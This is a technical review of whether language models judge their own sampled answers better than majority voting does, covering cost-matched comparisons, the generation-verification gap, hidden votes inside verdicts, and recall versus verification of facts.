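Suppose we have a budget of 80 units and two kinds of question, each with two possible answers. A sample is right 55% of the time on the first kind and 20% of the time on the second. As a judge, the model accepts right answers 60% of the time and wrong ones 50% of the time. Each verdict is independent, and the program returns the candidate with the most acceptances. The table also includes a better judge, which accepts right answers 80% of the time and wrong ones 40% of the time.

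| Method | Cost | Samples right 55% of the time | Samples right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over 16 samples | 16 | 65% | under 1% |
| 16 samples, four verdicts each | 80 | 70% | 32% |
| Vote over 80 samples | 80 | 81% | about 0% |
| 16 samples, four verdicts each from the better judge | 80 | 95% | 73% |

On the first kind of question, the weaker judge is more accurate than a vote over the same 16 samples but less accurate than a vote at equal cost. On the second kind, extra votes don't help, while even the weaker judge picks out many right answers. With that judge, voting would be the better use of the budget if more than about 74% of a benchmark's questions were of the first kind. With the better judge, verdicts would do better than voting on both kinds.

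Zhao and colleagues' experiment is far from an equal-cost comparison. Each question had 200 solutions with 50 verdicts each, and a verdict on an AIME solution took about 13,000 tokens. The verdicts therefore used about 130 million tokens per question, which cost about 650 dollars at the prices of the time. The preliminary round of ten verdicts would reduce this to about 200 dollars.

But spending the same amount on voting would probably not have changed the outcome. On AIME, a vote over 10,000 samples was no more accurate than a vote over 50. Going from 200 to 1,000 samples left the vote's score on MATH unchanged, raised it by two questions on LiveBench Math and lowered it by two on LiveBench Reasoning. The high cost therefore does little to show that voting could have produced the extra right answers, though it does raise the question of whether they were worth the money.

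Zhao and colleagues also tried a cheaper version, in which the smaller model Gemini 1.5 Flash judged Gemini 1.5 Pro's solutions. It cost about 12 dollars per question, roughly as much as a vote over 500 of Pro's samples. Choosing answers by Flash's verdicts was no longer better than voting on the two larger math sets, with 456 MATH questions and 119 LiveBench Math questions right, compared with 460 and 120 for a vote over 1,000 samples. It still got more questions right than the vote on AIME, seven compared with three, and on the puzzles, 84 compared with 73.

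The result on the puzzles may owe little to Flash's judgment of Pro's solutions. A vote among Flash's own samples also got 84 puzzles right, so Flash may have solved the puzzles itself and expressed its answers as verdicts. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) proposes checking for this by having the verifier answer the question without seeing any candidates. In one of its tests, on questions about videos, the verifier alone was 1.08 points more accurate than sampling and verifying together. When a model judges its own samples, this check amounts to drawing one more sample, so single-sample accuracy already provides the comparison.

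### The budget at which verification overtakes voting

Singhi and colleagues compared voting and verification across a wide range of budgets. In each experiment, the same model wrote the solutions and judged them, either as it was or after further training. They averaged the verdicts on each solution and returned the one with the highest average.

The further training used outside evidence. GPT-4o wrote example verdicts while seeing the correct solution, and Singhi and colleagues kept only those that agreed with the answer key. Results from the trained verifier therefore can't show what the original model was able to judge, so the table lists verifiers with and without this training separately. It gives budgets as multiples of what the vote needed.

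| Solutions from | Task | Judge | Budget to match the vote's best accuracy | Improvement on the vote | Budget for that improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | trained | 8 times | 3.8% | 128 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AIME 2024 | trained | 16 times | almost double | 256 times |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | MATH | trained | 64 times | 5.4% | 512 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH | same model, untrained | 4 times | 1.7% | 64 times |
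| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | same model, untrained | 4 times | 2.5% | 16 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B | GPQA-Diamond | same model, untrained | | 2.5% | 256 times |

Counting only solutions makes the verifier look more efficient than the vote because it leaves out the compute used for verdicts. With 32 verdicts on each solution, the trained Llama-3.1-8B verifier matched the vote with a quarter as many solutions. But each solution and its verdicts took 65 units of compute, because a verdict could be twice as long as a solution.

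The untrained models seem to need smaller budgets than the trained ones, but they are also larger. On the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the trained verifier reached a given accuracy with as little as one-sixteenth of the computation the untrained one needed. A small model judging itself would therefore need a much larger budget than the table's first row suggests.

The improvements from untrained verdicts also amount to very few questions. Singhi and colleagues used 128 MATH problems and 64 GPQA questions, and AIME 2025 has 30, so improvements of 1.7%, 2.5% and 2.5% are each about two questions at most. All three favor verdicts, which is consistent with a real advantage at high budgets, but none would be convincing alone.

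The accuracy of majority voting levelled off at around 128 solutions for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, and verification overtook it only at budgets where more votes no longer improved accuracy. Verification's gains over voting were largest on hard problems, with a relative improvement of up to 30% on the hardest level of MATH. This fits the invented example, in which verdicts are most useful when the right answer is among the samples but is rarely the most common one.

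Above that point, the program still has to divide its budget between solutions and verdicts. For the trained Llama verifier, the best number of solutions grew as the budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of verdicts per solution as the budget to the power 0.39. With ten times the budget, the best split would therefore have about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many verdicts on each. The program always returned the top-scored solution, so these results don't show how well a vote weighted by the same verdicts would do. Such a vote might overtake a plain vote at a smaller budget.

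Most users also have low sampling budgets, where voting is not always the best choice either. In *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026), letting the model write a longer first solution gave the best tested trade-off between token use and accuracy on math benchmarks. On CommonsenseQA, verification lowered accuracy by 4.17 points, while a vote over five samples raised it by 1.88 points but used about five times the tokens. The loss from verification resembles Huang and colleagues' results on the same benchmark three years earlier, and is consistent with the small gains that Lu and colleagues found when models checked their own answers to factual questions.

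### Programs and open-ended answers

For programming problems, a fair test compares a model's verdicts with agreement between program outputs. Running a short program usually takes far less compute than having a model write or read one. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) groups programs by their behaviour for this reason, and describes selection by a language model as expensive and inefficient. A tournament in the style of Singh and colleagues uses 64 model calls, 16 to write programs and 48 to compare them, so a matched comparison would be with grouping about 64 programs. Singh and colleagues did not include grouping as a baseline, even for the same 16 programs.

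The result would depend on how the programs are grouped. *Semantic Voting* (2026) runs every program on the same generated inputs and records either the output or the type of error. It then returns the shortest program from the largest group that behaved identically without failing. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) objects that two good programs may differ on one unusual input, which would put them in different groups. It instead returns the program whose outputs agree most with those of the others, input by input. With this rule, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 exceeded 40% accuracy with 32 samples. The rule is a form of MBR decoding that gives programs partial credit for agreeing on some of the inputs, so a tournament that beat only grouping by identical behavior would not have beaten the best consensus method.

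Grouping has weaknesses that verdicts might correct. *ExPairT-LLM* (2025), which uses a language model to compare programs in pairs, points out that the largest group may be wrong, or may contain programs that differ on untested inputs. Combining the two methods could also reduce the number of comparisons. If 16 programs fall into four groups, comparing one program from each group takes six pairwise comparisons, while comparing all 16 takes 120.

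For open-ended text, there is little evidence about verdicts on several answers from one model. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a pilot with 24 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Llama-3.3-70B wrote four answers to each prompt, GPT-4.1-mini chose among them, and the stronger GPT-5.2 provided reference scores. GPT-4.1-mini's scores correlated with the reference at 0.70 across all answers, but at only 0.29 among answers to the same prompt. It also gave tied scores in 69.4% of cases, and its choices recovered only 2.2% of the possible improvement. Because a different model supplied the verdicts, the pilot is only indirect evidence about how well Llama would judge its own answers.

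Wu and colleagues' experiment is closer to a comparison on the same samples. In it, reranking by the model's own verdicts gained no more than the better of two consensus methods that used no judge. Judging thirty candidates could take up to as much compute as generating thirty more, so with equal compute the consensus methods could have used a larger pool. MBR decoding with the model as its own judge did better, but it took about thirty times as many judge calls as reranking.

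The table below lists the results in which a model judged or debated its own answers. Empty cells mark figures that the studies do not report. The single-sample accuracy of GPT-5.4-mini is inferred from its share of recovered headroom. For Singhi and colleagues' experiments, the verdict column shows the improvement over the vote.

| Task | Model | N | Single sample | Vote | Verdict | Coverage | Cost matched |
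|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 Turbo, debate | 9 | 76.7% | 88.2% | 83.0% | | By number of responses |
| AIME 2024, second exam | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 200 | 6.7% | 26.7% | 53.3% | 73.3% | No |
| MATH | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 200 | 85.2% | 92.0% | 93.4% | 99.0% | No |
| LiveBench Math | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 200 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 67.5% | 82.0% | No |
| LiveBench Reasoning | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 200 | 45.0% | 53.6% | 69.3% | 97.9% | No |
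| AIME 2024, second exam | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 200 | 13.3% | 20.0% | 33.3% | | No |
| MATH | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 200 | 81.4% | 88.0% | 89.0% | | No |
| LiveBench Math | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 200 | 48.0% | 46.0% | 52.0% | | No |
| LiveBench Reasoning | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 200 | 46.4% | 60.0% | 60.0% | | No |
| AIME, 86 problems | GPT-5.4-mini | 8 | 34.7% | | 41.9% | 54.7% | |
| MATH, 128 problems | Llama-3.3-70B | | | | +1.7% | | Yes, at 64 times the vote's budget |
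| AIME 2025 | QwQ-32B | | | | +2.5% | | Yes, at 16 times the vote's budget |
| GPQA-Diamond, 64 questions | Llama-3.3-70B | | | | +2.5% | | Yes, at 256 times the vote's budget |

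## What a gain from verdicts shows about judgment and generation

In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro's verdicts picked the right answer to 22 more LiveBench puzzles than a vote over the same samples did. This suggests that the model judges answers better than it produces them. Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Choosing by verdicts returns more right answers than choosing at random from the same pool.
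2. Agreement among the samples does not explain the difference.
3. The extra computation that the verdicts use does not explain it either.
4. The model therefore tells right answers from wrong ones better than its sampling does.

An experiment can satisfy the first premise but not the other two. A common measure of the difference between judging and generating tests only the first premise.

### What the generation-verification gap compares

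Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of a model's answers after filtering by its own verdicts, minus their accuracy before filtering:

$$\text{gap}(f) = J(f[w]) - J(f)$$

J(f) is the single-sample accuracy of model f. Each verdict gives an answer a weight w, and f[w] is the distribution we get by multiplying each answer's probability by its weight and rescaling. If accepted answers have a weight of 1 and rejected ones a weight of 0, J(f[w]) is the accuracy of a random accepted answer.

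For a single question, let u be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The gap is then

$$\frac{E[uw]}{E[w]} - E[u] = \frac{\text{Cov}(u, w)}{E[w]}$$

so it is positive exactly when the verdicts correlate with correctness among answers to that question. Averaging these gaps over questions avoids the pooling problem that can inflate precision. But the gap compares verdicts only with a random sample, and a vote appears nowhere in the definition.

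In the paper's illustration, Weng earns 12 dollars an hour and babysits for 50 minutes, and the five sampled answers for her pay are 10, 10, 6, 10 and 8 dollars. The right answer is 10, so a random sample is right 60% of the time. Keeping only the answers that the model's verdicts mark as correct, two of the 10s and the 8, raises accuracy to 66.7%, a gap of 6.7 points. A majority vote over the same five samples returns 10, a gain of 40 points, so the verdicts cannot improve on the vote for this question.

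Song and colleagues measured the gap for base models, which have learned only to predict text. They drew 128 answers to each question and one verdict on each answer. The table shows some of their results on GSM8K. For each question in the last column, the program kept the answers for which the model gave the label "Correct" the highest probability.

| Model | Single-sample accuracy | Gap with written yes-or-no verdicts | Gap with the probability of "Correct" |
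|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 53.2% | 4.1 points | 7.4 points |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 63.9% | 1.8 points | −5.6 points |
| Llama-2-70B | 48.4% | 4.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Qwen-2-72B | 81.7% | 2.5 points | 2.4 points |

Most of these gaps are positive, so the first premise holds for most of these models. The gaps are also small compared with the ten points that voting gained for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same benchmark. However, that was a different model, and more verdicts on each answer might have widened the gaps.

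An accurate model has little room to improve, so Song and colleagues also divide each question's gap by the largest gap possible for that question. Qwen-2-72B's gap of 2.5 points corresponds to a relative gap of 20%. With some forms of verdict, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used to train the model, while the absolute gap showed no clear trend. Whether larger models are better at checking themselves therefore depends partly on which measure is used.

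### A vote inside the verdict

A positive gap can also come from an indirect vote, in which the model solves the problem again and accepts a candidate only if the two answers match. If the model gives answer a with probability $p_a$, it also accepts that answer with probability $p_a$. Among the accepted answers, each answer's share is then proportional to its squared probability, and the accuracy is

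$$\frac{p_c^2}{\sum_a p_a^2}$$

where c is the right answer. Take the earlier question with a right answer at 0.35 and wrong ones at 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20. Filtering raises accuracy from 35% to 46%, a gap of 11 points that comes entirely from agreement between two attempts. On the question with wrong answers at 0.45 and 0.20, it lowers accuracy to 34%. If the model solves the problem many times for each candidate, the most frequent answer gets the highest average score, and reranking becomes voting.

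Beating a plain vote is therefore better evidence than a positive gap, especially if the vote includes so many samples that adding more would not change its result. Even then, the verdicts could be votes from a different distribution, because the model may reach different answers when it solves the problem again under a stricter prompt.

A model might also favour familiar answers when it gives a verdict, without solving the problem. That would explain why verifiers in Lu and colleagues' analysis accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. The result would also make sense if the verifiers solved the problem again, since models that reason alike may make the same mistakes. The analysis left out models judging their own answers, where both effects should be strongest.

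Agreement among samples can influence a verdict more openly when the prompt lists the samples. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), an early study of self-evaluation, asked models with up to 52 billion parameters whether their own answers were true. In one version, the prompt also listed five samples as "brainstormed ideas". For a question about the third president of the United States, the list was James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington, and the model had to judge whether Monroe was the right answer.

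Seeing the list made the model's verdicts on short answers significantly better. The paper compares the method to self-consistency, and since Jefferson appears twice in the list, a model could reject Monroe by counting names. The improvement was smaller for programs and worked math solutions, where repetition is harder to spot. But the list might also help without any counting, by reminding the model of an answer it would recognize. Listing each different answer only once would remove the counts while still giving the model that reminder.

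The paper also reports that answers the model considered more likely true than false were much more accurate than its answers overall, and that this difference grew with model size. According to the paper, this suggests that models improve more at evaluating answers than at generating them as they get larger. But the comparison pools answers across questions, so part of the difference could come from models recognizing easy questions.

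### Telling checking apart from counting

A verifier that only solves the problem again accepts each answer about as often as the model produces it, so rare right answers help show whether a verifier is doing more than that. In Zhao and colleagues' AIME example, such a verifier would accept the right answer, 601, about 0.5% of the time, but the actual rate was 98%. Counting answers can't produce this result, though the researchers may have picked the problem because it was so striking.

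A systematic test would record whether the model accepts each minority answer, right or wrong. If it covered only the right ones, a model that simply favoured unusual answers would also do well. The test should also include questions that the vote got right, to count how often the model's verdicts replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

Another test would compare right and wrong answers that the model gives equally often to the same question. If its verdicts depend only on frequency, the right answer should score higher only half the time. This test would need many samples per question, because answers with equal counts in a small pool can have very different probabilities. In a pool of 16, an answer with a probability of 0.2 appears exactly five times in 12% of cases, and one with a probability of 0.4 does so in 16%. The test could also match the written solutions by probability, to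 rule out a preference for familiar text.

Some tasks let us check an answer without repeating the solution. If a coat costs 80 euros after a 20% discount, we can check that it originally cost 100 euros by taking 20% off 100, which gives 80. The same check on 96, which comes from the common mistake of adding 20% to 80, gives 76.80 instead of 80. We can also check a finished Sudoku grid for repeated numbers without solving the puzzle. 3SAT, in which the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that a list of conditions holds, allows this kind of check too.

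Lu and colleagues contrast these tasks with matrix multiplication, where they see no such shortcut for checking. There is one, which is to multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random vector and compare the results, but a language model may not use it. Differences between tasks are therefore only a rough guide to how a model reaches its verdicts.

Song and colleagues' results on 288 small sudoku puzzles show that an easy check does not guarantee a gain from verdicts. Filtering answers by the model's own verdicts raised Qwen-2-72B's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%, but most of the other models gained nothing or lost accuracy, even though the prompt explained how to do the check. Song and colleagues suggest that smaller models lacked the reasoning to carry it out, and that training data contains many examples of checking math but few of checking sudoku.

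Even the large gain doesn't prove that Qwen-2-72B checked the grids. Suppose the model produces the right grid 9% of the time and 91 different wrong grids 1% of the time each. If it judged each grid by solving the puzzle again and accepting only a match, accuracy among the accepted grids would rise from 9% to 47%. The acceptance rate for right grids would distinguish the two explanations. A model that solved the puzzle again would accept the right grid only 9% of the time, while one that checked the rules should accept it nearly always.

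### More thought per answer

Verdicts that pass all these tests could still be accurate because of extra reasoning. Majority voting with the same number of tokens only partly controls for this, because it uses the tokens to generate more answers instead of reasoning more about each one.

A closer comparison would let the model write single solutions as long as a solution and its verdicts combined. If these longer solutions were as accurate as the selected answers, the model would be no better at judging than at generating when it had equal time for both. If they were less accurate, seeing a finished candidate must help in a way that longer reasoning does not. The candidate might supply an idea that the model rarely has by itself, as the solution with the answer 601 may have done. Recognizing that the idea is right would still be judgment, even if the model solved part of the problem again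 in the process.

### Knowledge that one sample does not express

The argument so far treats voting as involving no judgment. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) offer a different view in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They ask how a model can improve by training on its own answers, since such training can't add information the model lacks. The improvement must come from knowledge that was already there but hard to access. They suggest that the model can recognize good answers more easily than it can generate them, and they call any process that shifts its output towards the answers it rates highest "sharpening".

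In their main analysis, the rating is simply the log-probability that the model gives to the whole response:

$$r(y \mid x) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The model π gives response y to question x with probability π(y | x). This probability is easy to calculate for a given response, but finding the response with the highest probability can be extremely hard, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. Scoring a response can therefore be easier than generating the best one, even when the score is the generator's own probability.

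Majority voting fits the same framework if a response's rating is the total probability of all responses that end in the same answer, which a vote estimates by counting. A prompted verdict also fits, since the rating can be whatever score the model gives when asked to judge the response. On this view, voting and reranking both draw out knowledge that is missing from a single sample, so there is no reason to credit only reranking with revealing it.

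Huang and colleagues tested the idea by drawing 50 responses per question at a temperature of 1 and returning the most probable one. This beat a random sample for every model on every task. Results against greedy decoding were mixed, though every model improved on at least one task. Majority voting usually gained more than ranking by probability. With gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on GSM8K, ranking by probability did worse as the number of responses grew, because short responses tend to be more probable but leave out reasoning the model needs.

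The view is right that voting reveals knowledge, but that knowledge is in the generator's distribution. Imagine a die that lands on six 30% of the time and on each other number 14% of the time. Someone who always bets on six will be right more often than someone who rolls a copy of the die and bets on the result, because always betting on six uses information about the die's probabilities. A vote likewise uses the generator's distribution, without the model judging any answers.

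Sharpening is mathematically related to hidden votes. One of Huang and colleagues' training methods, if it works perfectly, raises each response's probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales, where a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. At β = 1, this squares the probabilities of responses, just as a verifier that solves the problem again squares the probabilities of final answers. As β approaches zero, only the most probable response remains.

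Prompted verdicts can go beyond this, because a model need not give a high score to an answer it often produces. If it reliably scores rare right answers above common wrong ones, its verdicts contain information that the answer probabilities do not. The experiments by Huang and colleagues support the view that models hold unexpressed knowledge, but they did not test prompted verdicts, so they do not show that verdicts add to it. Calling every rating a form of verification does not distinguish ratings that involve judgment from those that do not.

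Training can also turn this knowledge into better single samples. When Huang and colleagues trained Phi3.5-Mini on its own most probable responses to MATH problems, random samples from the trained model were 19% more accurate, in relative terms, than the original model's greedy answers. On GSM8K the improvement was only 2%. Both figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best point during training. Song and colleagues trained Qwen-1.5 models on answers filtered by the models' own verdicts, and the generation-verification gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. A gap therefore describes a model at one stage of its training, and a small gap may mean that the model has become about as good at generating answers as it is at judging them.

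After this training, a small number of samples was more likely to contain a right answer, but a large number was less likely to. Song and colleagues suspect that the model failed to recognize right answers that it rarely gave, as we would expect of a hidden vote. If a right answer has a probability of 5% and a wrong one 50%, squaring the probabilities changes the odds from 1:10 to 1:100. However, the loss of coverage also occurred when a larger model, Qwen-1.5-72B, supplied the verdicts, so it isn't specific to models that vote for their own answers. It disappeared when the answer key replaced the verdicts.

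### Good judgment with little gain

A small gain doesn't show that a model has poor judgment either, because the model may already have used its judgment while writing the answer. Suppose its first draft is right 60% of the time. When it checks its drafts, it always notices the errors in half of the wrong ones, never notices those in the other half, and never rejects a right draft. If it answers without checking, keeping only the answers it judges right raises accuracy from 60% to 75%.

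Now suppose the model checks each draft as it works and writes a new one if it finds an error. Its single-sample accuracy rises to 72%, because it catches 20 of every 40 wrong drafts and gets 12 of those right on the second try. Filtering the finished answers raises accuracy to 75%, as before. The model judges equally well in both cases, but the measured gain from verdicts falls from 15 points to 3 because it can't detect most of the remaining errors.

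Lu and colleagues propose this explanation for the near-absence of gains among reasoning models. They found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1 to 2% from Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models, which gained more from separate verdicts. The pattern fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because a model can write "wait" without its check finding anything, and the model families differ in many other ways.

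A comparison within the Qwen3 family is more informative. Training Qwen3 base models to reason raised their accuracy by 35.4% on average. After this training, they gained less from checking their own answers but substantially more from checking other families' answers. They had therefore not become worse judges in general, although some of the improvement on other models' answers could come from the Qwen3 models solving the problems themselves.

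Song and colleagues' results show the same effect with a fixed judge. When Qwen-2-72B judged GSM8K answers by the probability it gave to "Correct", its verdicts raised accuracy by 24.9 points on answers from the 0.5-billion-parameter model in its family, 11.5 points on those from the 7-billion-parameter model and 2.4 points on its own. Room for improvement explains only part of this. The verdicts gained almost half of the roughly 24 points available to the 7-billion-parameter model, but only about an eighth of the 18 available to Qwen-2-72B. The rest fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that a strong model's errors are harder to detect.

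### Facts that a model recognizes before it can recall them

Selecting among samples also doesn't improve accuracy when none of them is right, however good the judge is. Factual questions are a clear case. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a disease that doesn't exist, with each fact stated in ten different ways. During training, they repeatedly asked the models to supply the answer, confirm it and reject a false one.

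The models learned to verify facts before they could produce them. With little exposure to a fact, they could do neither; with more, they could often recognize the answer but almost never generate it; and with enough, most models could do both. The gap between judging and generating was therefore largest when repeated sampling would have produced almost no right answers to choose from. Verdicts can improve accuracy only in a narrower range of exposure, where the model sometimes recalls the fact but often fails to.

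Davidson and colleagues found the same three stages in commercial models when they asked about stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models reached the stage of both recalling and verifying facts for recent stock prices, which many sources report, but never fully reached it for lottery numbers. GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time when asked once for the score of a basketball game from around 2013. It accepted the true score in 80% of cases and rejected an altered one in 88%.

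Guessing would be right half the time on the verification questions and almost never on the recall question, so these percentages do not show directly that the model verifies better than it recalls. The acceptance rates are more useful evidence. If GPT 5.4 judged a score only by recalling it again, it would accept the true score about 50% of the time. To reach 80%, it would also have to accept 60% of the scores that didn't match its memory, and so about 60% of the altered scores, but it accepted only 12% of them. The model therefore used knowledge in its verdicts that it often missed in a single attempt at recall.

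That knowledge might still show in the distribution of the model's answers. If the true score was the model's most probable answer for 80% of the games, a majority vote over many samples would be right just as often. Davidson and colleagues asked for each score only once, so they tested neither voting nor selection from several samples. They also altered the scores themselves, whereas a pool of samples would contain the model's own mistakes. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* found that models of every size had more trouble judging samples from larger models than from smaller ones, so results on one kind of wrong answer may not carry over to another.

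This difference may help explain why Song and colleagues found almost no gap on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine. Qwen-2-72B answered 41.45% of them correctly, and filtering its own answers changed that by less than a third of a percentage point. A model that recalls a fact wrongly may be unable to reject its own answer but still able to reject a false one that someone else made up.

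Further training can widen the gap or reverse it. When Davidson and colleagues trained their models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the original answers collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly. When they instead replaced the answer to a fact with a new one, the models switched to producing the new answer but accepted both answers as true. A random sample then usually gives the current answer, but the model's verdicts can't reliably distinguish it from the outdated one.
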